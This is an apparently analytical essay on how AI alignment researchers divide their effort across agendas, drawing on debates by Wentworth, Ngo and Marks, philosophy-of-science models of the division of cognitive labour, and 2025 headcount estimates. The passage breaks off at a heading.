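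Wentworth blames recruitment for much of this. He says most newcomers in recent years came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thinks the typical science student in these clubs isn't skilled enough to see how to start on the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, but wouldn't require the credential, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He has tried training people instead and found no substitute for years of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to form a largely separate community, so that the present field's standards don't lead them back to easier work.

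### Replies to the postmortem

Wentworth takes it as given that most of the field is streetlighting, though he links to earlier arguments for this and apologises for speculating about other researchers' thinking. This assumption makes his flinching model hard to test, because he also says that someone who flinches can always find another rationalisation. A researcher who gives a good reason for her choice therefore looks the same to him as one who gives a bad reason. The nearest thing he has to an experiment is a workshop in which people had to solve levels of a puzzle game without trial and error. Participants apparently reproduced one step of the model very reliably: they added an assumption and insisted that the puzzle was impossible without it.

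A critic who reviewed the essay in a comment under it calls this armchair psychologising and thinks most of the piece just complains that other researchers have different taste. The critic says that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers rightly prioritising tractable problems, and that Wentworth is wrong about the technical backgrounds of people at MATS, though neither gives figures on those backgrounds. But the critic accepts that companies have a real incentive to believe that alignment is easy.

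The critic also repeats a point by Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, while a few people do good work. If so, a large amount of weak alignment research isn't a sign that the field has failed. For someone choosing an agenda, it matters more whether the few good researchers can still get funding and find each other.

Wentworth's best evidence for his remedy is ILIAD, a theory conference where most participants saw ways to tackle the hard problems. But people who see no way into a problem rarely attend a conference about it, so selection could also explain his impression. Not everyone at ILIAD agreed with him. Vanessa Kosoy liked the essay, according to the critic, but Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise the conference, thought it dismissed a lot of solid work. He thinks theory is neglected and perhaps crucial, but admits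 that it may come too late while more practical methods succeed.

Another reader questioned whether physicists are the right model. Physicists can usually test a theory against nature, and where they can't, as in string theory, they have argued for decades about whether the work is worthwhile. Alignment theorists may also favor tractable problems over important ones, if they choose problems that allow elegant mathematics.

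### How to tell streetlighting from good judgement

The joke depends on the drunk knowing that he lost his keys in the park. Suppose that he isn't sure and that a search has a 50 per cent chance of finding the keys if they are under the streetlight, but only a 2 per cent chance if they are in the dark park. He should then search under the light unless he is more than 96 per cent sure that they are in the park.

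In the marginal-value formula, tractability is the light, and *w* is the chance that the keys are there. Two people who agree about how tractable Bob's work is can still disagree about whether he is streetlighting if they give debate different values of *w*.

Selection would lead most people to work on easier problems whether or not those were the right ones, as Wentworth himself points out. Good judgement would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone can't show which is responsible. A more informative test is whether earlier results on easy problems stayed useful as models improved. If each year's methods fail on the next year's models, their early success mostly reflected how easy it was to get results on those problems. If the methods keep working, the people who chose them probably judged tractability well.

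A funder could also run an experiment by giving some researchers on hard problems three years of funding, regardless of what they produce in the first year, and comparing them with similar researchers on ordinary one-year grants. If many of those with three-year grants make progress in the third year, short grants have been ending good work too early. If almost none do, Alice was probably right to leave, at least given her skills.

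For individuals, it helps to look at when they wrote down their reasons. If, before he started, Bob wrote down why debate matters and what result would make him stop, he can't have invented those reasons to protect a project already going well. He could still have chosen them to suit a topic he liked.

Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders offers some evidence for each side. Its interpretability team kept improving a score without knowing how useful that score was, as Wentworth's model predicts. But the team later published its disappointing results and changed direction, which fits the model less well.

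### Mentors, employers and funders

Newcomers often start on their mentor's topic, so training programmes tend to reproduce whatever the field already does. If every mentor trains the same number of future mentors, an agenda with ten times as many mentors as another keeps its tenfold lead, regardless of merit.

Newcomers can also copy a topic without learning the reasons for it. A commenter on Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened?* (2026) thinks many junior people did this with AI control, and that some of their work was wasted. Redwood Research, according to the commenter, had chosen control for reasons specific to its own position and the situation at the time. The commenter adds that small grants and training programmes led people to start building things on about their third day. The commenter would have had them spend six weeks reading and two more writing proposals, and suspects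 that mentors would have welcomed this more than the newcomers feared.

The availability of jobs affects what people work on even when they already know what they want to do. Another commenter cares a great deal about AI safety but still needed a grant and an official title to do anything significant. Grants and titles give people an income and a way to explain their work to new acquaintances and family. Few people can go without both for long, so an agenda that no organisation supports loses researchers who believe in it.

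Funders have to judge work they often can't evaluate in detail. Wentworth said he would rather the field had no funding than government funding. He expects politicians to defer to the field's typical researcher, and if most of the work is poor, newcomers will learn from it and good researchers will have trouble finding each other. In the same exchange, an opponent pointed out that France, which publicly funds its mathematicians and gives many of them permanent posts, has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, nearly as many as the United States. But mathematicians can check a proof, while an alignment paper can contain a correct proof and still have nothing to do with real AI systems. A funder who rewards alignment publications therefore learns less about their value.

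Benchmarks have a similar weakness. A commenter on Ngo's essay who worked on the study *Safetywashing* reports that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. A researcher can raise her score on such a benchmark just by using a more capable model, and a reader who sees only the score may mistake this for progress in safety.

People also get almost no credit for work they decide not to do. Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague says that at a retreat in early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem. The group published none of them and kept working on theory. He thinks that if it had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people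 and raising money until 2026. Outsiders can't easily reward this restraint, since anyone can claim to have held back a good idea.

How much attention people get depends partly on which community they belong to. One commenter thought former employees of AI companies get more respect than theorists who never joined one, citing a YouTube search that returned many talks by Ngo and few by the theorist Scott Garrabrant. Others replied that in their circles working at such a company hurts a person's reputation, and that Garrabrant is very well respected. Newcomers may mistake the preferences of the first group they meet for those of the whole field.

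These accounts are mostly anecdotes. Neither Wentworth nor his critics give figures for how training places, jobs or grants are divided between topics, so it is hard to say which of these influences is strongest.

### Problems that will be solved anyway

Wentworth has argued that the greatest dangers are where feedback is worst, because people can prevent foreseeable failures without much research. In November 2025, Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, applied a similar idea to choosing research problems. He distinguishes "legible" problems, which company leaders and policymakers can easily recognise, from "illegible" ones, which they tend to miss. He argues that researchers should favour illegible problems because companies have their own reasons to solve the legible ones.

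Suppose a company won't release a powerful system until it has fixed a problem that everyone can see. It expects to fix the problem in 2032. A few people are working on a second problem, which the company's leaders don't recognise. If a researcher helps to fix the first problem a year early, the company releases the system in 2031, and the people working on the second problem have one year less to solve it. Her work is useful considered alone, but it may make the outcome worse.

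The example assumes that the company would wait. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, one commenter defends a version of Dai's argument, and another replies that it confuses two levels of recognition, since a problem may be obvious enough for a company to assign people to it but not obvious enough for the world to hold back AI until somebody solves it. If the company is going to release the system in 2031 anyway, fixing the visible problem before then is an improvement.

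The second commenter accepts a weaker conclusion. When a problem is easy to recognise, more people will work on it as it gets worse, so one more researcher adds less than she might think. She may do more good by making a hidden problem visible, or by measuring risks so that companies and governments react sooner. The commenter thinks most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably achieve much more as evaluators outside the company.

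Hidden problems are also hard to work on. The defender of Dai's argument concedes that most such research may be useless, but thinks even a list of dead ends would help once everyone starts paying attention. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, worries that researchers glamorise work whose value is hard to see. He thinks practical applications are a good test of which insights are real. Someone who follows Dai's advice gives up much of that test and will also find it harder to get funding, for the same reason Alice did.

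### Ngo on "pragmatic alignment"

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities over the past decade. He says prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He uses "pragmatic alignment" to mean the habit of justifying work by its expected effect on the world while almost never publicly criticising people who misuse such arguments. The future could go in so many ways that someone who already wants to do a piece of work can usually find one in which it helps.

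Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano and others developed it as a first step towards supervising systems that people can't easily check, and it turned out to make language models much more pleasant to use. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet. One reason they gave was that models would be more honest if they could look things up. As far as Ngo knows, ChatGPT then inherited much of WebGPT's code.

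The pattern was similar at other labs. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, known for the idea of debate as a form of oversight, helped start the company's first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. In its first paper, Anthropic described a general language assistant as a way to study alignment, but it had to build the assistant first.

People at all three companies could say that someone else would do the work if they didn't, but that person was often an alignment researcher at one of the other two companies who could use the same excuse. If each of three groups correctly believes that another will go ahead, each can count its own effect as zero, even though together they caused the whole result. The replaceability formula has this weakness whenever the possible replacements also use it.

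Ngo also criticises the "overhang" argument. An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or easy improvements that could later make progress very sudden, so people argued that using it up early was safer. He thinks its proponents sped up whichever part of AI development they liked and assumed that some other part would slow everything down later. A commenter replied that the argument was about slowing the last and most dangerous steps, not about delaying dangerous AI. If dangerous AI arrives earlier, less computing power is available, so those steps should take longer. Marks thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

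The larger disagreement is about what would have happened otherwise. Marks says he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He says he would change his career if those choices had made things worse, but he isn't convinced they did. Today's models mostly write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor, and they can help with some safety work. He thinks both probably result largely from companies building AI from language models. Another commenter estimates that people concerned about safety brought AI forward by two to four years at most. A third thinks Google, Facebook and others would have kept developing AI without them, under leaders who had never talked about human extinction.

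Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than he expected, but attributes most of this to luck. He argues that people reasoned badly, but doesn't claim to know whether faster progress was bad overall, because he thinks nobody can estimate that reliably. He points out that Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback originally didn't mention ChatGPT. It also left out a result from Christiano's own team, in which people preferred a model trained with human feedback to one more than 100 times its size trained without it. Ngo later accepted that this result may be much exaggerated, because the model had been trained to match the preferences of people like those who judged it.

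He also withdrew a claim that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an important paper on how models improve with size, after a commenter said the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months. He later learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, had praised a follow-up paper on human feedback when it came out, which moved him somewhat towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet.

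The history gives good evidence that work done for the sake of alignment ended up in commercial products, but much weaker evidence about the net effect. It still gives a researcher reason to trust her case for a project less than usual if that case depends on what competitors would otherwise have done and the project also offers money and status.

Ngo recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for themselves and many others, and state publicly which beliefs their choice depends on. The first rule can lead to conclusions he doesn't want. One critic argued that if everyone who fears AI refused to build it, only people without that fear would be left to do so.

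### Safety work inside a frontier company

Most of the dispute about Ngo's history is about whether people who worry about AI should work for the companies building the most advanced systems. Marks, who works for one, gives reasons for and against in his replies to Ngo.

He thinks many safety researchers should get some experience with the systems companies sell. They may find simple improvements that outsiders miss, learn how training affects behaviour, and know how to install a new safeguard quickly when needed. He has also found Anthropic's leaders generally reasonable when safety staff make requests, though he admits that if they have fooled him, they could fool a newcomer too.

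He is less impressed by the idea of joining a company to gain influence over it. Employees will lose bargaining power as AI does more of the research, and at Anthropic many of the people building more capable models already care about safety, so one more would change little. Safety researchers are also less needed for work that makes products both safer and more valuable, because the company can assign other staff to it.

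Marks thinks that speeding up the AI company a person prefers is very unlikely to be her best way to improve the world. He considers it substantially better to work on a company's safety team or at an outside group such as METR, Redwood Research or the UK's AI Security Institute.

The job may also affect a person's judgement. Kulveit thinks that people at these companies change their beliefs until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, and he doubts that most of them decide to do harm for money. He thinks intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people find cleverer justifications. Ngo says that most alignment researchers he knew at OpenAI became worse at resisting such pressures, while he and Daniel Kokotajlo became better at it without planning to. Kokotajlo's later influence as a critic owed a lot to his having worked there, but his example is a poor reason for others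 to join, because far more people join and stay than leave and speak out.

Companies also influence which results outsiders see. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, says researchers were told to answer questions about existential risk by calling such talk alarmist and turning to AI's benefits. The safety team could publish more freely only after months of internal argument. The resistance came from middle managers who didn't expect AGI soon, not from senior leaders.

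Marks tests his own work by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know the results. If he would, he probably isn't doing it just to help Anthropic win. He has been publishing less recently, partly because some of his work reveals how Anthropic trains its models or would make competitors' products more valuable, and he admits that this may be a bad sign. He advises anyone considering a job at an AI company to talk it over with thoughtful people who don't work at one, because staff may overstate the good that the company or the job would do.

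## How individual choices add up across a research community

Alignment researchers could be poorly spread across agendas even if they all ignored money and status and drew the same conclusions from the same evidence. If each person chose the agenda most likely to succeed, they would all choose the same one, and nobody would be working on an alternative if it failed.

Philosophers of science study how a community splits its people between different approaches to a question, which they call the "division of cognitive labour". *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) gives the example of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or guess at the structure and build models. Each chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building could have worked.

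Kitcher also gave real cases, including continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and most geologists eventually accepted it. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because those few kept working on it, even if the evidence at the time made their choice unreasonable.

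### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose ten researchers can each work on a main method or a long shot, and only one of the two needs to succeed. If *n* people work on the main method, it succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.7ⁿ), where 0.8 is the chance that it can work at all and 1 − 0.7ⁿ is the chance that *n* people get it working if it can. If *n* people work on the long shot, it succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − 0.7ⁿ), independently of the main method.

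The table also shows credit. If a method succeeds, the people working on it share one unit of credit equally.

| On the main method | On the long shot | Chance of at least one success | Expected credit per person, main method | Expected credit per person, long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.7774 | 0.078 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.7956 | 0.085 | 0.120 |
| 8 | 2 | **0.8041** | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.8040 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
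| 6 | 4 | 0.7953 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.7768 | 0.133 | 0.067 |

The tenth person on the main method raises its chance of success by only 1 percentage point. If that person tries the long shot instead, it has a 12 per cent chance of working. This helps in the 23 per cent of cases where the other nine fail, so it raises the overall chance of success by about 2.8 points. An 8 to 2 split is best, and 7 to 3 is almost exactly as good. A 5 to 5 split is no better than putting all ten on the main method.

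The 8 to 2 split can arise without anyone organising it, if each researcher seeks the most credit. When all ten are on the main method, each can expect 0.078 units of credit, while someone who moves to the long shot alone can expect 0.12. A second researcher then gains by following. After that, nobody gains by switching. A third researcher who left the main method would expect 0.088 instead of 0.094, and either of the two on the long shot would expect 0.085 instead of 0.102 if they returned. Kitcher used this kind of argument to show that scientists who only want a prize can serve their community better than scientists who each pick the most promising method.

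Researchers who cared only about the outcome would also reach 8 to 2 if they knew these figures and could see what everyone else was doing. People who use the marginal-value formula are trying to choose this way. Kitcher considered this an altruistic standard, since it may require someone to work on a method that she and all her colleagues think is inferior.

The split that people settle on isn't always the best one. Kitcher simplified his calculations by assuming that the two methods never both succeed. Suppose the chances that the methods can work are 0.6 and 0.3, and at most one of them can. Splitting the group is then much more valuable, because the second method can work only when the main one can't. The best split is 6 to 4, which succeeds with probability 0.757, compared with 0.583 if everyone uses the main method. But people seeking credit still settle on 8 to 2, which succeeds with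 probability 0.718, because the credit each person can expect depends only on how likely their method is to succeed and how many people share the credit.

### When everyone should work on the same thing

Small changes to the example can make a split pointless or harmful.

| Assumption | All ten on the main method | 8 to 2 | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods are independent | 0.777 | 0.804 | 8 to 2 |
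| The long shot can work only if the main method can | 0.777 | 0.766 | 10 to 0 |
| The long shot needs at least four people | 0.777 | 0.754 | 6 to 4 (0.795) |
| The long shot needs at least five people | 0.777 | 0.754 | 10 to 0 |
| Everyone has half as much time | 0.666 | 0.655 | 10 to 0 |

If both methods depend on the same assumption about AI, they may fail together. The long shot then doesn't protect against the main method failing, and the two people working on it would do more good on the main method. But their expected credit hasn't changed, so they have no personal reason to go back. Asking what would make two agendas both fail helps show whether they diversify the community's work.

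A minimum team size causes the opposite problem. If the long shot needs four people, moving four would help, but one person who moves alone achieves nothing. Even if four moved together, each would expect slightly less credit than before (0.076 instead of 0.078), so they would probably stay. If the long shot needed only two people, a pair who moved together would gain, although neither would gain alone. Kitcher suggested that laboratories help because a director who changes direction takes the graduate students along.

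All the researchers should work on the main method unless there are at least seven of them, in which case at least one should try the long shot. If progress accumulates steadily, ten people with half the time can make as much progress as five with all of it, so a shorter deadline also favours concentrating on the main method.

Kitcher reached a similar conclusion about rival theories. Suppose a community gains 10 units if everyone develops the true theory and loses 10 if everyone develops the false one. If it instead divides its members between the theories, it has a 50 per cent chance of learning which is true. That knowledge is worth 5 units, so dividing is worth 2.5 units on average. If the favoured theory has a 55 per cent chance of being true, uniting behind it is worth only 1 unit, so the community should divide. At 70 per cent, uniting is worth 4 units, so the community should unite.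 If time is so short that dividing has only a 10 per cent chance of settling the question, dividing is worth 0.5 units, and the community should unite even at 55 per cent.

### Rewarding only the first discoverer

In the ten-researcher example, both methods earn credit if both succeed. In real science, the first person to make a discovery usually gets nearly all the credit, even if someone else was only a week behind. Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained this rule as a way to divide effort between research programmes for the greatest benefit to society. A second discovery of the same molecular structure is worth little, so rewarding it would draw people into unneeded work.

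The rule makes long shots less attractive. Suppose that only the earlier success earns credit, and that if both methods succeed, each is equally likely to be first. With eight people on the main method and two on the long shot, each person on the long shot now expects 0.064 units and would get 0.080 by returning to the main method. After one of them returns, the other expects 0.074 and would get 0.078 by returning too. All ten end up on the main method, and the chance of success falls to 0.777. In this case the rule moves too many people to the main method, though the result depends on the researchers sharing credit equally within each method. The same rule would help if too many people were on long shots to begin with.

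The rule also affects which results people check. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Strevens's defence of the rule assumes published findings will replicate, while the rule discourages people from trying to replicate them. This is a serious problem in alignment, where an independent check of a safety method may be worth more than another new method. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) argues that, once we account for how news of discoveries spreads, the rule no longer looks like a fair reward for useful work and can put some scientists at a disadvantage.

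### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, scientists know every method's chance of success before they choose. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models scientists who have to find out which approaches are promising as they work. It represents a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, which is a combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory, and its height is the importance of what a scientist would learn by using it. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. Scientists start on the flat part and see only the squares they reach and those next to them.

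The scientists follow one of three rules. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to move uphill. "Followers" prefer neighbouring squares that somebody has already visited, if these are higher than their own. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited. In the simulations, ten mavericks found both peaks 99 per cent of the time, whereas ten followers never did. A group of 400 followers explored only 17 per cent of the valuable squares. Adding ten mavericks to a group that size raised the figure to 28 per cent, a larger rise than the mavericks seemed able to produce alone. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks lead followers to explore more. They guessed that being a maverick demands more of a scientist, and therefore recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks.

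Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson then found two mistakes in the code (*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, 2015). Controls on flat ground stood still 98 per cent of the time. Followers would move to a visited square that was only as high as their own, so a lone follower stepped back and forth between two squares forever. The table gives the results for groups of ten before and after the corrections. The average times cover only the runs in which a group found both peaks.

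| Rule | Found both peaks, original | Average steps, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

With the code corrected, mavericks had no clear advantage, and they no longer helped followers. On their own, 100 followers explored 23 per cent of the valuable squares. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers explored 21 per cent, so all the extra progress came from the mavericks' own work.

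Alexander and colleagues also tried groups in which everyone followed the same rule, modelled on flocks of birds. When the scientists kept their distance from each other, half the groups of 100 found both peaks within 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks. However, these scientists also had occasional insights about which way the nearest peak lay, so the comparison somewhat favours them.

In Kitcher's model, a community can benefit when its members work on different things. Weisberg and Muldoon claimed that it may also benefit when members have different ways of choosing what to work on. The corrected simulations don't weaken the case for working on different things, but they don't show that a field needs a mixture of conformists and rebels to get that variety.

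The effect of copying also depends on the shape of the landscape. Alexander and colleagues built more rugged landscapes, in which the value of one belief depends on which others a scientist holds. When those values were random, copying a colleague's improvements made practically no difference to the final result, but when they followed a regular pattern, copying could halve the time it took to reach a good position. Nobody knows which kind of landscape alignment resembles, so these models are a poor basis for advice on how much its researchers should copy each other.

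Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, built a different landscape model that does show a benefit from mixing types. Some of her scientists are "explorers", who look for new approaches, and others are "extractors", who develop approaches that have already worked. The mixture helps only if scientists can change topic easily and also know about work unlike their own. Such a benefit seems plausible for interpretability, where someone can move to a colleague's new idea within weeks. It is less plausible for agendas that take years to learn, because few extractors could follow an explorer into them.

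*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language but found that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow could change those results considerably. None of the versions of the model includes funding, deadlines or disagreement about which discoveries are important.

### Who hears about whose results

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, asked whether scientists might do better if they heard less about each other's work. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his 2007 model using doctors who choose between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works 50 per cent of the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random belief about which drug is better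 and prescribes the one she thinks is better. She then uses Bayes's rule to update her belief on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.

If all the doctors give up on the new drug, nobody collects more data on it and the mistake becomes permanent. This can easily happen because the difference between the drugs is so small that a trial on 1,000 patients would make the better one look worse about 46 per cent of the time. If every doctor sees every result, one run of bad luck can put them all off at once. If each hears from only two colleagues, someone will probably continue with the new drug, and the others may eventually return to it after seeing her results. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug.

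In a later version, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that extreme starting beliefs can have the same effect as limited information, because stubborn people take longer to give up. But scientists who are both stubborn and poorly informed never agree. A community therefore needs its members to differ long enough for a fair test but eventually agree.

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the 2007 simulations with success rates of up to 70 per cent for the better option, up to 6,000 trials per round, and groups of up to 100 researchers. Having fewer connections helped only when the group was small, its members collected little data at a time, and the two options were nearly equal. Otherwise it just slowed everyone down. If the new drug worked 55 per cent of the time, for example, a study of 1,000 patients would mislead the doctors less than one time in a thousand.

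Some alignment agendas might fall within that narrow range, since they have few researchers and noisy evidence. But recommending secrecy on this basis would be rash, because larger experiments and more people also protect a good idea from a run of bad luck, without delaying everyone else. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn more generally that whatever keeps scientists' practices diverse can also stop them from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

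In Zollman's model, the better drug stays better, but alignment researchers study systems that change every few months, and the best method may change with them. *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* models this kind of situation. If conditions change fast enough, a closely connected network does little better in the long run than people choosing at random. The best networks combine one large, closely connected group with several small communities that make different choices and exchange information with it slowly. Alignment's small theoretical groups might help the field in this way, as long as the large group notices when one of them finds something.

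### Where alignment departs from the models

Kitcher's chemists can recognise the right structure when they find it, but alignment researchers disagree about what would count as success, and a method may appear to work until it fails on a far more capable system. Suppose a developer can use only one method and nobody can tell whether it has worked. The developer will use the main method, so the two people on the long shot contribute nothing, and an 8 to 2 split succeeds with probability 0.754, compared with 0.777 if all ten work on the main method. The split is worthwhile only if the developer has at least a 47 per cent chance of noticing in time that the main method has failed. Better evaluations raise that chance, which makes it more useful to have alternatives.

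Late recognition also weakens the incentive to try something unusual. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that funders would recognise a success on the long shot soon enough to reward it. A researcher who switches to it alone then expects 0.06 units of credit instead of 0.12. That is less than the 0.078 she gets by staying, so nobody switches.

Geologists could be wrong about continental drift for decades without serious harm, and du Toit's work was still useful when they changed their minds. If the decisive evidence about alignment comes only from a dangerous system, its developer will need alternatives that are already usable, so it may not be enough for a few people to keep working on an idea. A small group that expects to be needed late has a reason to spend some of its time writing up its results and building tools that others could start using quickly.

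The ten-researcher example assumes that one successful method is enough, but many people expect safety to come from several imperfect measures used together, such as better training, monitoring and control. If both methods must succeed, putting all ten researchers on the main method gives no chance of success, an 8 to 2 split gives a 15 per cent chance, and a 5 to 5 split gives the best chance, 22 per cent. Researchers who share credit only with others working on the same method would still settle at 8 to 2. An agenda can therefore need more people than its own prospects suggest if other agendas won't work without it.

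Finally, some alignment work may do harm, for example by making AI systems more capable, whereas a failed attempt to work out a molecule's structure wastes only time. Moving two people to the long shot raises the chance of success by 0.027, but if their work raised the chance of a catastrophe by more than that, the group would be better off without it. Diversity of opinion is dangerous here because one optimist may be enough to cause the harm. If ten researchers independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead.

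### Diversity that nobody planned

Most researchers probably don't calculate stable splits. They work on what they believe in, and they spread out across approaches because their beliefs differ. Kitcher left differences of opinion out of most of his calculations to keep them simple, but these differences can produce much of the spread that he attributed to prizes.

Suppose each of the ten researchers decides for herself which method is better, and each has a 20 per cent chance of preferring the long shot. On average, two will choose it, and the group's average chance of success will be 0.797. This achieves nearly three quarters of the gain from a planned 8 to 2 split, even though nobody has considered anyone else's choice. By the figures in the example, those who prefer the long shot are mistaken, but they are still useful to the group. Du Toit would have been useful in the same way even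 if the case against continental drift had been as strong as it looked.

How much researchers disagree about what to work on depends on how hard the evidence is to interpret, which may be unrelated to how much diversity the community needs in its research.

| Chance that each researcher prefers the long shot | Average chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.777 |
| 5 per cent | 0.785 |
| 20 per cent | 0.797 |
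| 50 per cent | 0.761 |

If the evidence is too unclear for researchers to choose better than chance, they do worse than if they had all chosen the main method.

The benefit also disappears if people don't form their views independently. Suppose all ten follow the same respected researcher, who has a 20 per cent chance of preferring the long shot. Each is as likely to choose it as before, but now either all of them choose it or none do, and their average chance of success falls to about 0.70. Newcomers who read the same few essays and train under the same few mentors are partly in this position.

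Sharing evidence therefore has a drawback, because it makes researchers' views more alike as well as more accurate. Kitcher discusses a possible solution, which is to separate what a scientist believes from what she works on. Researchers could then share everything they know, agree on each idea's chance of success, and still work on different ideas. Some would have to spend years on ideas they think will probably fail, which only makes sense if they see themselves as part of a group. Steven Byrnes's "diplomatic" reason for studying brain-like AI, that few people are preparing for it, fits this approach. He also believes that language models will plateau, which makes him more like du Toit. People with both kinds of reason are probably more likely to persist, since few can stay motivated for years just because others are neglecting an area.

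Unplanned disagreement also doesn't adjust when a field grows. With 20 researchers instead of 10, the best split is 13 to 7, so the share of people on the long shot should rise from 20 to 35 per cent. But having ten more colleagues gives nobody a reason to think the long shot is more likely to succeed. Somebody has to notice that the main method is getting crowded and act on it. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that whether a community reaches a good distribution depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. Alignment funders are well placed to correct the balance, since they can see many people's plans at once and pay for work that too few have chosen.

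## How alignment researchers are spread across agendas, and attempts to change it

A funder who wants to correct the balance between agendas first needs to know how many people work on each. Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, and the two best counts, both from 2025, differ even on the total.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers, with another 500 working on policy, governance and advocacy. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment. It also includes, for example, tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The author guessed the size of 67 active organisations from their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Adding up the entries by category gives the following breakdown.

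| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Language-model safety | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | 2% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Everything else | 26 | 4% |

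Each organisation appears in only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count under interpretability and all 30 of Google DeepMind's under miscellaneous, although both companies have an interpretability team and several others. Moving Anthropic to miscellaneous would lower interpretability's share from 20 to 14 per cent, while moving Google DeepMind to interpretability instead would raise it to 25 per cent.

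The total is probably too low. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and the author agreed that the count misses company staff who spend only part of their time on safety. Another commenter noticed that the author's estimates for past years keep rising, and inferred that the true current number is 50 to 100 per cent higher than the estimate, or 900 to 1,200. The author replied that the upward revision is partly due to a simplification in the new model, which uses each organisation's present size for every year since it was founded and so counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010.

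### Counting by agenda

Arb Research estimates headcount by agenda instead of by organisation. The next table shows the total estimated headcount for each area and the number of papers and posts Arb lists.

| Area | Full-time equivalents | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting and studying models' behaviour | 810 or more | 222 |
| Interpretability | 380–930 | 202 |
| Evaluations | 360 or more | 183 |
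| Theory | 14–73 | 65 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 40–65 | 62 |
| Using AI to align AI | 20–80 | 25 |
| Safety by construction | 12–115 | 13 |

Even the low estimates add up to more than 1,600 people, nearly three times the other count. At least 500 of them come from one entry, iterative alignment, which covers the companies' routine work on correcting their models. The review also lists many people, including Nanda, under several agendas, so adding its entries counts them more than once. This double counting probably explains much of the gap in interpretability, where the sum is at least three times the 122 in the other count. The theory figure is too low because the review gives no headcount for agent foundations. The figure for using AI to align AI leaves out debate.

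Theory has about 8 per cent of the listed papers and posts but at most a few per cent of the people. This gap may reflect how the reviewers collected the work rather than how productive theorists are. According to the review's *Methodology* page, they checked every post on the Alignment Forum and every LessWrong post about AI, but found academic papers by searching for a few phrases, such as "AI alignment" and "AI safety", and by following about 120 researchers. They could therefore easily find theorists who write on those two sites, but may have missed academics who describe the same problems in other terms. They also included only about 700 of the 2,000 or more links they collected, so the number of papers depends partly on what they thought worth including.

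The entries contain some errors. The first version gave AE Studio's three papers titles that didn't exist, though the links were correct. A commenter from the company pointed this out and suspected that a language model had invented the titles. The reviewers have since corrected them.

### Growth and money

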